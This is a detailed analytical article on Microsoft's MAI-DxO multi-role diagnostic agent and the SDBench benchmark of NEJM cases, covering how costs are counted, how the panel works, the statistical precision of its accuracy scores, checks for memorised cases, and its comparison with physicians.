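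Nori and colleagues acknowledge this problem and list several other omissions, including delays during an acute illness, tests that the local hospital can't perform, and insurers' rules on approval and payment. The estimates also leave out the time doctors spend writing reports, equipment maintenance and the patient's travel. They exclude the cost of running the AI system too, but this is negligible, at about 15 cents per case in the preprint.

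A more serious omission is that SDBench doesn't count the cost of a wrong diagnosis. It stops adding up costs once the agent gives a diagnosis, so an agent that orders one cheap test and guesses badly looks economical. A real patient would probably come back for more tests, perhaps after weeks of the wrong treatment. SDBench's cost figures therefore make sense only alongside its accuracy figures. Older programs for sequential diagnosis weighed the cost of a test against the expected loss from a wrong answer.

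Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that benchmarks should assess how safely a system works and how carefully it uses resources, as well as its final outputs. SDBench's dollar figure measures resource use reasonably well but reflects little about safety. If an agent orders an unnecessary lung biopsy, its total includes the price of the biopsy but not the risk of a collapsed lung.

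A cost comparison can change considerably depending on what is counted. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. SDBench has no separate price for a referral to a specialist, so an agent can't gain or lose by recommending one. The study's ratio therefore isn't directly comparable with one based on SDBench costs.

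Despite these gaps, the estimates are useful for comparing agents because the same price list applies to all of them. If every price, including the visit fee, were 40% too high, every total would be 40% too high and the agents' ranking would stay the same.

The ranking is less reliable when agents order different kinds of tests. Suppose one agent orders an MRI for $1,500 and another orders a biopsy for $1,200. The second agent spends less, but the first would spend less in a country where the MRI costs $300 and the biopsy $600. Prices would have to change much more to reverse the result of the hand sanitizer case, where one agent spent over four times as much as the other. A difference of a few hundred dollars is less reliable, and none of these figures is a measured saving. EconoTimes likewise notes that the cost estimates in the *Science* results do not represent hospital spending.

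Costs in the preprint and *Science* versions of the study may not be directly comparable. The instructions for the released benchmark describe a separate "grounded costing" step after each evaluation, so part of any difference could come from a change in how the researchers priced tests.

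## How MAI-DxO works up a case

All of MAI-DxO's medical knowledge comes from its base model. Nori and colleagues designed the system with advice from physicians and developed it mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it can run on other base models without changes to its structure.

### One model, five roles

The base model writes the lines of five imaginary doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a differential diagnosis of the three most likely diseases, ranked by probability, and revises it after every new finding.
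- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that best separate the leading diseases.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favorite. This role looks for signs of anchoring, points out findings that the leading diagnosis leaves unexplained, and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests a cheaper test if it would be just as informative, and can veto an expensive one that is unlikely to reveal much.
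- Dr. Checklist works silently, making sure that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent. Valid names matter because the Gatekeeper refuses vague orders.

In the preprint's panel, the same model writes every member's part, and only Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of diagnoses. A South Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, instead describes several AI doctors who each propose a diagnosis and then debate it.

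MAI-DxO's five roles share the same knowledge because they all run on one base model. In a hospital, a blood specialist may recognize a disease that a heart specialist has never seen. But if the base model has no information about a disease, none of the five roles can suggest it. The roles can only help the model use the information it has, for example by making it look for evidence against its first idea.

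The differential is limited to three diseases. As 字母榜 points out, the second and third stay under consideration even when the first looks convincing. But Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests to separate the leading diseases, so a disease in fourth place has little influence on what the panel orders. In NEJM cases the answer is often rare and may start well below third place, where it needs a new finding or an objection from Dr. Challenger to move up.

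### From a new finding to a decision

After each set of replies from the Gatekeeper, the panel holds what Nori and colleagues call a "Chain of Debate", in which the roles comment on the new findings and agree on the next action. They can diagnose only if their certainty is above a threshold.

The transcript of Case 18-2025, the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, includes the panel's comments for the two rounds in which it ordered tests. The second of these followed the normal IgG4 result.

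1. The panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its differential, ahead of lymphoma, and named a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney as the decisive test.
2. Dr. Test-Chooser added leg X-rays, because they are cheap and Erdheim-Chester disease has a typical pattern on them. This role also added the BRAF mutation test, which could use the same biopsy tissue and would help to guide treatment.
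3. Dr. Challenger considered what would happen if the biopsy looked like lymphoma. Lymphoma would then move into first place, and the X-rays would still be useful because it seldom causes the same bone pattern.
4. Dr. Stewardship confirmed that there were no more than three tests and no repeats. This role accepted the biopsy as essential under a rule requiring proof from tissue, and approved the order.

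This exchange takes only a few lines, and nobody objects. The earlier round was similar. Dr. Challenger said bone involvement could point to Erdheim-Chester disease, but agreed to start with the IgG4 test because it was quicker and cheaper. The panel barely debates in these rounds, although it may disagree more in cases where it starts with a wrong idea.

The limit of three tests also allows more than three, because one order can combine several. In the earlier round, the three orders covered five tests: a blood count with a metabolic panel, two markers of inflammation, and the IgG4 test.

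When the panel gives a diagnosis, it receives an automatic message to check whether it is sure. The message includes instructions to consider other diseases and any further tests that could confirm or rule out the diagnosis, and to prefer questions and cheaper or less invasive tests. The panel can then repeat its diagnosis or continue investigating. The plain prompt that Nori and colleagues used to test models without MAI-DxO has no such check.

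### What makes a test informative

Nori and colleagues describe Dr. Hypothesis as updating probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but the differentials in the transcript rank diagnoses without giving probabilities. A language model can follow this instruction by producing a sensible new ranking without doing any arithmetic. Still, the Bayesian arithmetic explains what Dr. Test-Chooser is supposed to look for.

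Suppose the panel has narrowed a case like this one to two diseases, and thinks IgG4-related disease has a probability of 60% and Erdheim-Chester disease 40%. It is considering two tests, for which all the figures here are invented:

- Leg X-rays show abnormally dense bone in 90% of patients with Erdheim-Chester disease and 5% of those with IgG4-related disease.
- A repeat CT scan of the abdomen shows thickened tissue around the kidneys in 95% of patients like this one, whichever of the two diseases they have.

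| | IgG4-related disease | Erdheim-Chester disease |
|---|---|---|
| Before either test | 60% | 40% |
| X-rays show dense bone | 8% | 92% |
| X-rays are normal | 93% | 7% |
| CT shows thickened tissue | 60% | 40% |
| CT shows no thickened tissue | 60% | 40% |

For the first X-ray result, the calculation is:

(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.36 / 0.39 ≈ 92%

Dense bone is 18 times as common in one disease as in the other, so seeing it changes their probabilities a lot. Thickened tissue is equally common in both, so looking for it on a CT scan wouldn't help choose between them, even if the scan detected it very accurately.

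A test's value can also be measured by how much it improves accuracy. With no further tests, the panel would name IgG4-related disease and be right 60% of the time. After the X-rays, it would name whichever disease had become more likely and be right 93% of the time. The 93% is the 36% of patients who have Erdheim-Chester disease and dense bone, plus the 57% who have IgG4-related disease and normal X-rays. With the CT scan instead, it would still be right 60% of the time.

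The panel then considers price. If the X-rays cost $150 and the CT scan costs $1,000, the panel should clearly order the X-rays. If an MRI of the legs would reveal the abnormality just as often but cost $1,500, Dr. Stewardship should object to it.

If the two leading diseases in another case both made the leg bones dense, the same X-rays would separate them no better than the CT scan does here. Dr. Test-Chooser therefore depends on Dr. Hypothesis to list the right diseases.

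Nori and colleagues think plain o3 was weak at this kind of choice. When they read cases in which it disagreed with MAI-DxO, they found that o3 tended to order tests that were reasonable for the suspected diseases, rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most for the money. A doctor could justify the repeat CT scan for either disease, for example, but it wouldn't help to decide between them.

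### The five variants

Nori and colleagues tested five variants of MAI-DxO, which share one structure but have different abilities switched on. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, they are:

- Instant answer: the panel gives a diagnosis from the opening text alone.
- Questions only: the panel can ask questions but can't order tests, so each case costs one visit.
- Budgeted: the panel has a spending limit. Before an order goes out, a separate call to a language model estimates the price of each test and the total so far, and the panel can cancel tests in response.
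- No budget: the full panel works without a limit or price estimates. Dr. Stewardship still objects to wasteful tests.
- Ensemble: several no-budget panels work on the same case independently, and a further panel chooses the best of their diagnoses.

The questions-only variant can still get information about earlier scans by asking for it, as the full panel did in Case 18-2025.

The researchers can set the budgeted variant's spending limit wherever they like. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, reports that a tighter budget than the $2,241 one described earlier cut the *Science* version's average cost to $1,303 per case, about a quarter of what the panel spent without a limit. Accuracy was still 79.6%, a loss of fewer than four percentage points. Much of the extra money probably went on confirming diagnoses that the panel already favored.

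#### How the ensemble counts its costs

The ensemble's cost is the total for all the tests that its panels order, with duplicates counted once. In this invented case, three panels investigate the same patient:

| Panel | Tests | Cost alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blood count ($30), chest CT ($900) | $930 |
| B | Blood count ($30), brain MRI ($1,500) | $1,530 |
| C | Blood count ($30), chest CT ($900), lung biopsy ($1,800) | $2,730 |

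Separately, the three panels would spend $5,190. The ensemble pays for one blood count and one chest CT, so its bill is $4,230.

In the preprint, a single no-budget panel using o3 cost an average of $4,735 per case, and the ensemble cost $7,184. Just two panels with no tests in common would have cost about $9,500, so the ensemble's panels must have ordered many of the same tests.

Charging for duplicate tests only once is fair, because a hospital could do one blood count and share the result with everyone. In the simulation, though, if two panels order a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper could generate a different result for each, and the ensemble would get two results while being charged for one test.

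A patient might also object to the ensemble because its panels don't share results. Panel C could order a lung biopsy after panel A had already found the diagnosis on a CT scan. A sensible team of doctors would have cancelled that biopsy, but the ensemble's bill includes it.

Running several panels can help because a language model can take a different path each time it works on a case, so one panel may avoid another's mistake. The benefit was smaller than it would be with independent panels. If two panels each diagnosed 82% of cases correctly, about the accuracy of a single panel in the preprint, and their errors were unrelated, at least one would be right in 97% of cases. The ensemble reached 85.5%, so either its panels often made the same mistakes or the final panel often chose the wrong answer. Shared mistakes are likely, since every panel used the same base model.

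### Two cases in which the plain model went wrong

The first is the hand sanitizer case described earlier, in which plain o3 reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431 and MAI-DxO reached the right one for $795. Nori and colleagues trace the difference to the first round, when Dr. Hypothesis noted that the timing of the illness made it important to consider toxins the patient could have been exposed to in the hospital.

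Plain o3's idea that antibiotics had poisoned the patient was reasonable, because hospital patients also receive antibiotics, but it wrongly fixed on that one exposure. More generally, Nori and colleagues found that Dr. Stewardship made the panel consider whether it could get the same information more cheaply, often by asking the patient, rather than simply rejecting expensive tests.

字母榜 describes a second case, from the *Science* paper. For several months the patient had had weak legs and had fallen repeatedly. The patient also bruised easily, had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. GPT-5 with a plain prompt focused on nerve disease, including disease of the nerves that control automatic functions such as blood pressure. It ordered a series of tests, then attributed the symptoms to a combination of factors and missed the actual cause.

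MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with two facts from the patient's history, a gastric bypass and a diet with very little fruit. Gastric bypass surgery, which makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut, can leave people short of vitamins. These clues pointed to scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C that weakens blood vessels and gums, and a blood test confirmed it.

Nerve disease explains weak legs and falls well, but it doesn't explain bleeding gums. Dr. Challenger's role is to raise this kind of objection, and 字母榜 uses the same symptoms in a hypothetical example of how the role works. The example doesn't show that Dr. Challenger changed the outcome of the actual case, since Dr. Hypothesis could have added scurvy to the list of possible diagnoses without an objection from another role.

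These cases illustrate how the panel can help, but they don't show how often it does. The researchers picked them from cases in which the two systems disagreed, and there must be others in which the plain model was right and MAI-DxO was wrong. With GPT-5 as the base model, the panel raised accuracy by about four percentage points, a net gain of about 13 of the 304 cases. It could have corrected 13 of the plain model's mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 40 and made 27. Chance also plays a part, since plain GPT-5 might have suggested scurvy on another run.

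It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires five roles. The plain prompt has instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but none about cost, whereas MAI-DxO has a role devoted to saving money. This may be partly why plain o3 ordered the brain MRI, and adding one sentence about cost to its prompt might have made it more careful. Testing that revised prompt on the same cases would show how much of the saving comes from the panel, and removing one role at a time would show which roles matter.

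## What language models scored, with and without MAI-DxO

In the *Science* paper, MAI-DxO scored 83.2% with GPT-5 as its base model and no spending limit. GPT-5 with a plain prompt scored 78.9% on the same 304 NEJM cases. According to 字母榜, visits and tests cost an average of $5,430 per case with MAI-DxO, about 35% less than the $8,409 with the plain prompt.

| Agent (*Science* version) | Accuracy | Correct cases out of 304 | Cost per case |
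|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 78.9% | 240 | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 83.2% | 253 | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 80.9% | 246 | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, tighter budget | 79.6% | 242 | $1,303 |

Microsoft also advertises a cost-optimized version that scored 81%. EconoTimes reports that its estimated cost was less than half that of "comparison systems". This fits the $2,241 version, which spent 27% as much as plain GPT-5, 41% as much as MAI-DxO without a budget, and 47% as much as the physicians with references. With the tighter budget, MAI-DxO spent 85% less than plain GPT-5 but solved two more cases.

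Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO with models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. The Chinese outlet IT之家 (2026), in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, reports that the best results came from GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5, so the high scores don't depend on a single model version. The article gives no separate score for GPT-5.5, so it is unclear how much MAI-DxO improved the newer model's results.

### How precise the scores are

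Each score in the table probably comes from a single run through the 304 cases, because all four percentages correspond to a whole number of cases. Only about 30% of percentages with one decimal place do, so four matches would be unlikely if the scores were averages over many runs.

For a single run with 253 correct diagnoses, the usual 95% interval is:

- **Accuracy:** 253 / 304 ≈ 0.832
- **Standard error:** √(0.832 × 0.168 / 304) ≈ 0.021
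- **Interval:** 0.832 ± 1.96 × 0.021, or about 79% to 87%

MAI-DxO's score could easily have been a few points higher or lower on a different set of 304 equally hard NEJM cases. The interval doesn't account for differences between ordinary patients and NEJM cases, or for any errors by the Gatekeeper and the Judge.

Plain GPT-5's interval, about 74% to 84%, overlaps with MAI-DxO's, but this doesn't show that the difference between them is luck, because both worked on the same cases. Only cases that one solved and the other missed help compare them, so the strength of the evidence depends on how the 13-case difference arose. If MAI-DxO corrected 13 of GPT-5's mistakes and made no new ones, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be 1 in 8,192. If it corrected 40 and made 27 new ones, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 7% of the time.

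For the preprint, Nori and colleagues tested whether chance could explain MAI-DxO's lead. For each case, a program randomly swapped the two agents' results or left them alone. It repeated this 10,000 times for the whole set and counted how often MAI-DxO's lead was at least as big as the real one. With o3 as the base model, the no-budget version solved ten more cases than the plain model, which was not a statistically significant gain. The gain with GPT-5 was only slightly larger, at 13 cases. Still, MAI-DxO came out ahead with both base models, which makes a small real benefit more likely than either result would alone.

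### The preprint's scores and the accuracy-cost frontier

The preprint's main results used o3:

| Agent (preprint) | Accuracy | Correct cases out of 304 | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | 150 | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | 239 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | 243 | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | 249 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | 260 | $7,184 |

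An agent is on the accuracy-cost frontier if no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. All three versions of MAI-DxO are on the frontier, and each is the best choice for someone, depending on how much that person would pay for extra accuracy. o3 alone isn't on it, because all three versions cost less and solve more cases. GPT-4o isn't either, because the budgeted version of MAI-DxO costs $348 less per case and solves 93 more cases.

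The table shows roughly what the extra accuracy costs. Removing the budget adds $2,338 per case, or about $711,000 over 304 cases, and yields six more correct diagnoses at about $118,000 each. Switching from the version without a budget to the ensemble yields 11 more, at about $68,000 each. In the *Science* results, loosening the tighter budget costs about $71,000 per extra correct diagnosis, and removing the budget costs about $138,000. These figures are very rough, because a difference of two or three cases would change them a lot. Based on them, a hospital with limited money should probably choose a budgeted version, unless a missed diagnosis would be unusually harmful.

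Nori and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek with the plain prompt. Models that ordered few tests diagnosed roughly 30% to 50% of cases correctly. Those that tested extensively reached 70% to 79%, at $4,000 to $7,900 per case. Exceptions included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost less per case and was more accurate than Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus.

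Nori and colleagues describe the weaker models' low spending as a false economy, because these models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one. This is plausible, but it doesn't mean a model has to spend a lot to be accurate. Stronger models know more medicine and also order more tests, so it is hard to separate the two effects by comparing models. The budgeted version of MAI-DxO separates them better because it uses the same base model as plain o3. It spent 69% less than plain o3 and lost no accuracy, so most of plain o3's spending contributed little to its score.

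#### Why a newer model barely changed the plain score

Plain GPT-5 solved 240 cases and plain o3 solved 239. That is surprising, since GPT-5 is the newer model and OpenAI's successor to o3.

The o3 ensemble solved 260 of the 304 cases, so ambiguous cases or a strict Judge did not cap SDBench scores just below 80%. At least 20 of the cases that either plain model missed were solvable under the preprint's Judge. Physicians who regraded the ensemble's diagnoses on the held-out cases accepted at least 51 of 56, or 91%.

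Alternatively, the two scores may not be strictly comparable. If the *Science* version used a stricter Judge, for example, GPT-5 could have been better at diagnosis and still received almost the same score. Running both models under the released configuration would settle this.

GPT-5 may also have been no better than o3 at this task with a plain prompt. The plain prompt has no instruction to make a differential diagnosis or check for contradictory evidence, so a model could know enough to solve a case and still commit to a diagnosis too early. MAI-DxO's scores without a budget are slightly further apart, at 249 cases with o3 and 253 with GPT-5, but a difference of four cases could easily be due to chance.

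### What the base model contributes and what the panel adds

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from its base model. In the preprint, o3 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-4o when both ran without MAI-DxO. Adding MAI-DxO to o3 raised its score by another three points, or by seven with the ensemble version.

The base model also accounts for most of the lead over physicians. Physicians with references scored 36.1% in the *Science* version, and MAI-DxO's AI panel beat them by 47.1 points. Plain GPT-5, a single model with a short prompt, beat them by 42.8 points, or 91% of that lead. Antipov makes the same point, as does Yesil (2026) in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*.

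Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes the preprint's 85.5% score to "a multi-agent AI system" and reports that such systems have improved diagnostic accuracy by 7% to more than 60% over a single agent. MAI-DxO's no-budget version fell below that range with strong base models, with relative improvements of about 4% for o3 and 5% for GPT-5.

#### Larger gains for weaker models

MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models in the preprint. The gain was statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, the two OpenAI reasoning models tested, for which the significant benefit was lower cost. Weaker models gained the most, though Nori and colleagues limit the finding to models that are already "sufficiently capable."

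MAI-DxO's panel seems to give a weaker model a structure it would not have produced itself. A model that never lists alternative diseases has to list three, and one that tends to stop early has to consider objections. A stronger model already does much of this without instructions, so the roles mainly help it spend less on tests.

Weaker models gain more points from the panel partly because they have more mistakes to correct. GPT-5 alone missed 64 cases, and the panel reduced that number by 13, or 20%. A hypothetical model that scored 50% alone and gained 11 points with the panel would go from 152 missed cases to about 119, a 22% reduction. Its gain in percentage points would be more than twice GPT-5's, but the panel would have removed about the same share of its errors. By this measure, the panel may help strong models almost as much as it helps some weaker ones.

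For patients, though, the number of extra correct diagnoses matters more than the share of errors removed, and MAI-DxO has added few correct diagnoses with strong models. Its average gain of 11 points therefore poorly predicts what it would add to a model released today. The gains of three or four points with o3 and GPT-5 are a better guide, and they could shrink further if newer models make fewer mistakes on their own.

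#### The ensemble had more attempts

The ensemble correctly diagnosed 21 more cases than plain o3, a statistically significant gain. But the ensemble had several attempts at each case and plain o3 had only one, and repeated attempts can help even without a panel.

A fairer comparison would give plain o3 the same number of attempts and let it choose among its own answers, but the preprint doesn't include one. If that raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to, say, 83%, the panel would account for only about two and a half of the seven percentage points.

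#### The saving is clearer than the accuracy gain

The evidence that MAI-DxO saves money is stronger. Without a budget, it spent 40% less than plain o3 and 35% less than plain GPT-5. With a budget, it spent 69% less than plain o3 and 73% less than plain GPT-5, and was slightly more accurate than both. Savings this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and Nori and colleagues found the reduction with o3 statistically significant.

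The saving is impressive partly because the plain models spent so much. Plain GPT-5 spent $8,409 per case, 78% more than the $4,725 that physicians with references spent. The panel is a good way to reduce this spending, but adding a sentence about cost to the plain prompt might work nearly as well.

### Whether the models had already seen the cases

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have trained on the NEJM articles used to build SDBench, even though the articles are behind a paywall. A model that had memorized an article could recognize the case from its opening text and name the disease without working out the diagnosis.

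To check whether the models were remembering published cases, the researchers compared the 248 older cases with the 56 held-out ones, which NEJM published in 2024 and 2025. Most of the held-out cases appeared after the models' training data ended. If memory had helped much, scores should have been lower on the newer cases.

Scores were not lower on the 56 held-out cases, which are newer than the other 248. MAI-DxO with o3 solved 47 of the held-out cases, or 83.9%. If that run used the same settings as the no-budget version, which solved 249 of all 304 cases, then MAI-DxO solved 202 of the 248 older cases, or 81.5%. The ensemble also did better on the newer cases, where the Judge accepted 49 or 50 of its 56 diagnoses, or about 88%, compared with about 85% on the older cases.

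This is good evidence against memory as the main explanation for the scores, but weaker evidence against a modest effect, because 56 cases is a small sample. The no-budget version's 2.4-point difference has a 95% interval from about 8 points worse on the newer cases to 13 points better. The newer cases might also have been easier, which would hide some benefit from memory on the older ones.

The comparison also checks for overfitting, which here would mean adjusting the panel's instructions to suit particular cases. MAI-DxO did equally well on cases that the researchers had not used in development, so its instructions probably work for NEJM cases in general.

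Memorized articles are a bigger problem for comparing models with physicians than for comparing MAI-DxO with a plain model. If GPT-5 has memorized an article, it can use it with either prompt, so MAI-DxO's saving and small gain in accuracy would be hard to explain by memorization alone.

#### The check is weaker for newer models

A caption in the preprint describes the held-out cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but the main text says only that most of them were published after the models' training cut-off dates. The number published after the cut-off varies by model.

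NEJM publishes about 40 of these cases a year, so 56 cases ending in late May 2025 go back to about the start of 2024. OpenAI gives o3 a cut-off date of June 2024, so roughly 40 of the 56 cases were published too late to be in its training data. For GPT-5, whose cut-off is the end of September 2024, the number is about 26.

The later cut-off can't have added much to GPT-5's total by itself. About 14 cases fall between the two dates, and a system that solves 84% of such cases would get about 12 of them right without having seen them. The later cut-off has a greater effect on the check for memorization, because it leaves only 26 unseen cases. A single diagnosis changes the score on those cases by almost four points, so comparing seen and unseen cases would detect only a very large effect of memory. For the newer GPT-5.5, there may be no unseen cases left among the 304.

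The 56 test cases were also no longer new to the researchers by the time of the *Science* paper. They had published results on them in June 2025 and could have used what they learned to improve MAI-DxO. Nori and colleagues report the later results on validation and test cases combined. The preprint called its 248 older cases the validation set, and adding the 56 gives 304, so the 83.2% probably covers the same two groups. A separate *Science* score for the 56 would be useful, but it would be weaker evidence of performance on new cases than the June 2025 score.

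The best remedy is to use newer cases. By December 2026, NEJM had probably published more than 50 cases since the most recent one in SDBench, enough for a new held-out set about as large as the old one. Nori and colleagues tried this approach with Case 18-2025, running MAI-DxO on it the day it was published. The diagnosis was correct, but a single case is weak evidence of accuracy.

An easier test needs no new cases. MAI-DxO's instant-answer variant diagnoses from the opening text alone, which is often too vague to identify a rare disease. If a base model did much better with this variant on older cases than on newer ones, a likely reason would be that it remembered the older articles. The full version is less suited to this test because a model with enough findings can reach the right answer whether or not it remembers the article.

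### Release and independent tests

SDBench's code is public, but checking these scores requires a license for the NEJM cases. The five free synthetic cases are too few to replace them, because a single diagnosis would shift accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The project page links to the prompt and code for a baseline agent, which uses GPT-5 by default, and explains how to substitute another model or agent. It doesn't mention MAI-DxO. A team with a license could therefore repeat the plain-prompt run that scored 78.9% fairly directly, but might have to rebuild MAI-DxO's five-role panel from published descriptions to check its score of 83.2%.

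The scores in both tables come from Microsoft. All 15 authors work there and, according to Antipov, own shares in the company. Antipov reported on 24 October 2026 that nobody had independently repeated the results, but they had been published only two days earlier, so the lack of a replication was not a sign of a problem.

Other researchers had started to rebuild parts of the work before the release. *GraphDx* (July 2026) introduces a competing diagnostic system and compares it with MAI-DxO and plain prompting, using three base models (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3) in a simulation called ClinicSim. All the systems have the same simulated patient, test-result generator and judge, so differences in the scores should come from the systems themselves.

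This kind of test is useful because it runs MAI-DxO outside the environment its developers built, but it can't confirm the 83.2%, because the simulation and base models are different. Microsoft had not released MAI-DxO when it announced the system, so the version in *GraphDx* may also differ from the original. Researchers have less reason to refine a competitor's system than their own.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) adapts SDBench's format to hospital records of people who came to an emergency department with chest pain. In its benchmark, EDBench-CP, the agent starts with what was known at triage, the first assessment on arrival, then orders one test or examination at a time at a fixed price and decides when to stop. The benchmark reports accuracy, cost and how often an agent misses a dangerous condition. SDBench does not measure the last of these, so missing a heart attack would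 lower a system's accuracy by the same amount as missing a harmless rash.

EDBench-CP doesn't test the NEJM results either. A team outside Microsoft could learn the most by licensing the 304 cases, adding those published since, and running plain GPT-5 and a rebuilt MAI-DxO several times each. Repeated runs would show how much the scores vary by chance, and the newer cases would show whether the scores depend on memorized cases.

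## The comparison with physicians

In both versions of the study, MAI-DxO solved most of the NEJM cases and the physicians missed most of them. How far that result applies outside the simulation depends on who the physicians were, what they could consult and how they had to work.

### The preprint's 21 physicians

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians practising in the US or the UK. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years, and the middle half had between 6 and 24 years.

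The physicians started from the same opening text as the AI systems and typed their questions, test orders and diagnosis into a chat window. Each physician was given cases from the held-out set of 56, in a different random order. They could take as long and order as many tests as they liked. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period and didn't tell them which of their diagnoses were correct.

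The researchers also told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was mainly because the NEJM cases are online, so a physician who searched for the details of a case might find the published answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, and the study was meant to measure what the physicians could do themselves.

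The physicians gave 764 diagnoses, about 36 each, and 19.9% were correct. In an average case, a physician asked 6.6 questions, ordered 7.2 tests, took 11.8 minutes and spent $2,963. As with the models, physicians who spent more tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was weaker.

The best physician scored 41%, but was less accurate and more expensive than GPT-4o with a plain prompt. Part of that physician's lead over the others was probably luck. If all 21 physicians had been equally good, with a 20% chance of solving each of 36 cases, the top scorer would typically have reached about 33%. The actual top score was higher, which suggests that some physicians were better than others at diagnosing these cases.

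### What the *Science* version added

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors*, a BMJ blog post, that the study had denied physicians the textbooks, colleagues and other resources that define modern medical practice. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* listed much the same restrictions and asked whether Microsoft's claim was right.

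The *Science* version addresses part of this criticism. Physicians scored 22.3% without references and 36.1% when they could use textbooks and online sources. According to Antipov, the participants were general practitioners, hospital doctors and emergency doctors, and each still worked alone, without colleagues to consult.

References seem to have raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 13.8 percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if similar physicians worked on similar cases with and without references. Neither Antipov nor EconoTimes reports how many physicians took part, how the researchers divided the cases among them, or what stopped a physician with internet access from finding the NEJM article.

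If some physicians did find the article, their score would be too high and the true gap between them and Microsoft's system would be larger, which would strengthen Microsoft's claim. AI-written search summaries could also have raised the physicians' score. A very strict filter would have lowered it by blocking pages that a doctor would normally use.

The condition with references is the better comparison for almost any practical purpose. Working doctors can look things up, and a language model has already been trained on a large amount of medical text, so denying references to both puts the doctors at a disadvantage. The condition without references is still useful for the narrower question of how much a generalist can do from memory.

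### From 2.3 times as accurate to more than four

The ratio reported in headlines depends mostly on which human score is used as the denominator. For physicians with references, the ratio is 83.2 / 36.1 ≈ 2.3.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science*, physicians with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 47.1 |
| *Science*, unaided physicians | 83.2% | 22.3% | 3.7 | 60.9 |
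| Preprint, unaided physicians, budgeted MAI-DxO | 79.9% | 19.9% | 4.0 | 60.0 |
| Preprint, unaided physicians, ensemble | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 65.6 |

News reports of the *Science* paper used both of its ratios. Reuters wrote "more than twice as accurate", while ummid.com used the larger figure in its headline, *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). 박 gives both 3.7 and 2.3 and explains which physicians each refers to, but the subheading applies 3.7 to emergencies as well as rare diseases, when the ratio for the emergency records was only about 1.7.

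Ratios like these change a lot because the physicians' scores are low. Physicians with references scored 13.8 points higher than the 22.3% of unaided physicians, an increase of more than half, which lowers the ratio of MAI-DxO's score to theirs from 3.7 to 2.3. The ratio of missed diagnoses changes less. MAI-DxO missed 16.8% of cases, while physicians missed 63.9% with references and 77.7% without, or 3.8 and 4.6 times as many.

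### What the physicians spent

SDBench adds no cost for a wrong answer, so it helps to compare the cost per correct diagnosis, which is the cost per case divided by accuracy. In the preprint, this was about $14,900 for physicians ($2,963 / 0.199) and $3,000 for the budgeted version of MAI-DxO. In the *Science* version, it was about $13,100 for physicians with references, who spent $4,725 per case, and $6,500 for MAI-DxO without a budget. MAI-DxO without a budget cost more per case than these physicians but about half as much per correct diagnosis.

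Physicians with references spent 59% more per case than the unaided physicians in the preprint. They may have found more diseases to consider and ordered more tests to check for them, but the researchers may also have priced tests differently in the later study.

The preprint's claim that MAI-DxO cost about 20% less than physicians, a difference of $566 per case, is weaker than its accuracy claim. A physician who switched back and forth between questions and tests paid the $300 visit fee repeatedly. Physicians asked an average of 6.6 questions per case, so visit fees could make up anything from $300 to almost $2,000 of their average cost. Two extra visits would account for the whole saving. In a real hospital, a doctor can usually go back and ask the patient another question without creating a new bill.

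### Whether 56 cases and 21 physicians are enough

Nori and colleagues scored the AI systems on all 304 cases but the physicians only on the 56 held-out ones. MAI-DxO did slightly better on those 56 than on the full set, which suggests that the physicians were not given unusually hard cases. Comparing both on the 56 would widen the gap by about two points.

Comparing MAI-DxO with the physicians on the same 56 cases would probably also shrink its cost saving. Its costs averaged $5,084 per case on those 56, about 7% more than the $4,735 average on all 304. If the budgeted version's costs rose by the same proportion, they would average about $2,570 per case on the physicians' cases, and its saving would fall from 19% to 13%.

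Carvalho and colleagues argue that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. The generalists' 764 diagnoses are not independent observations, because each case received about 14 answers. If hardly any generalist has seen the disease in a case, nearly all 14 answers will be wrong, and together they show little more than that the case is hard. Replacing one case that everybody missed with one that everybody solved would raise the physicians' average by 1.8 points.

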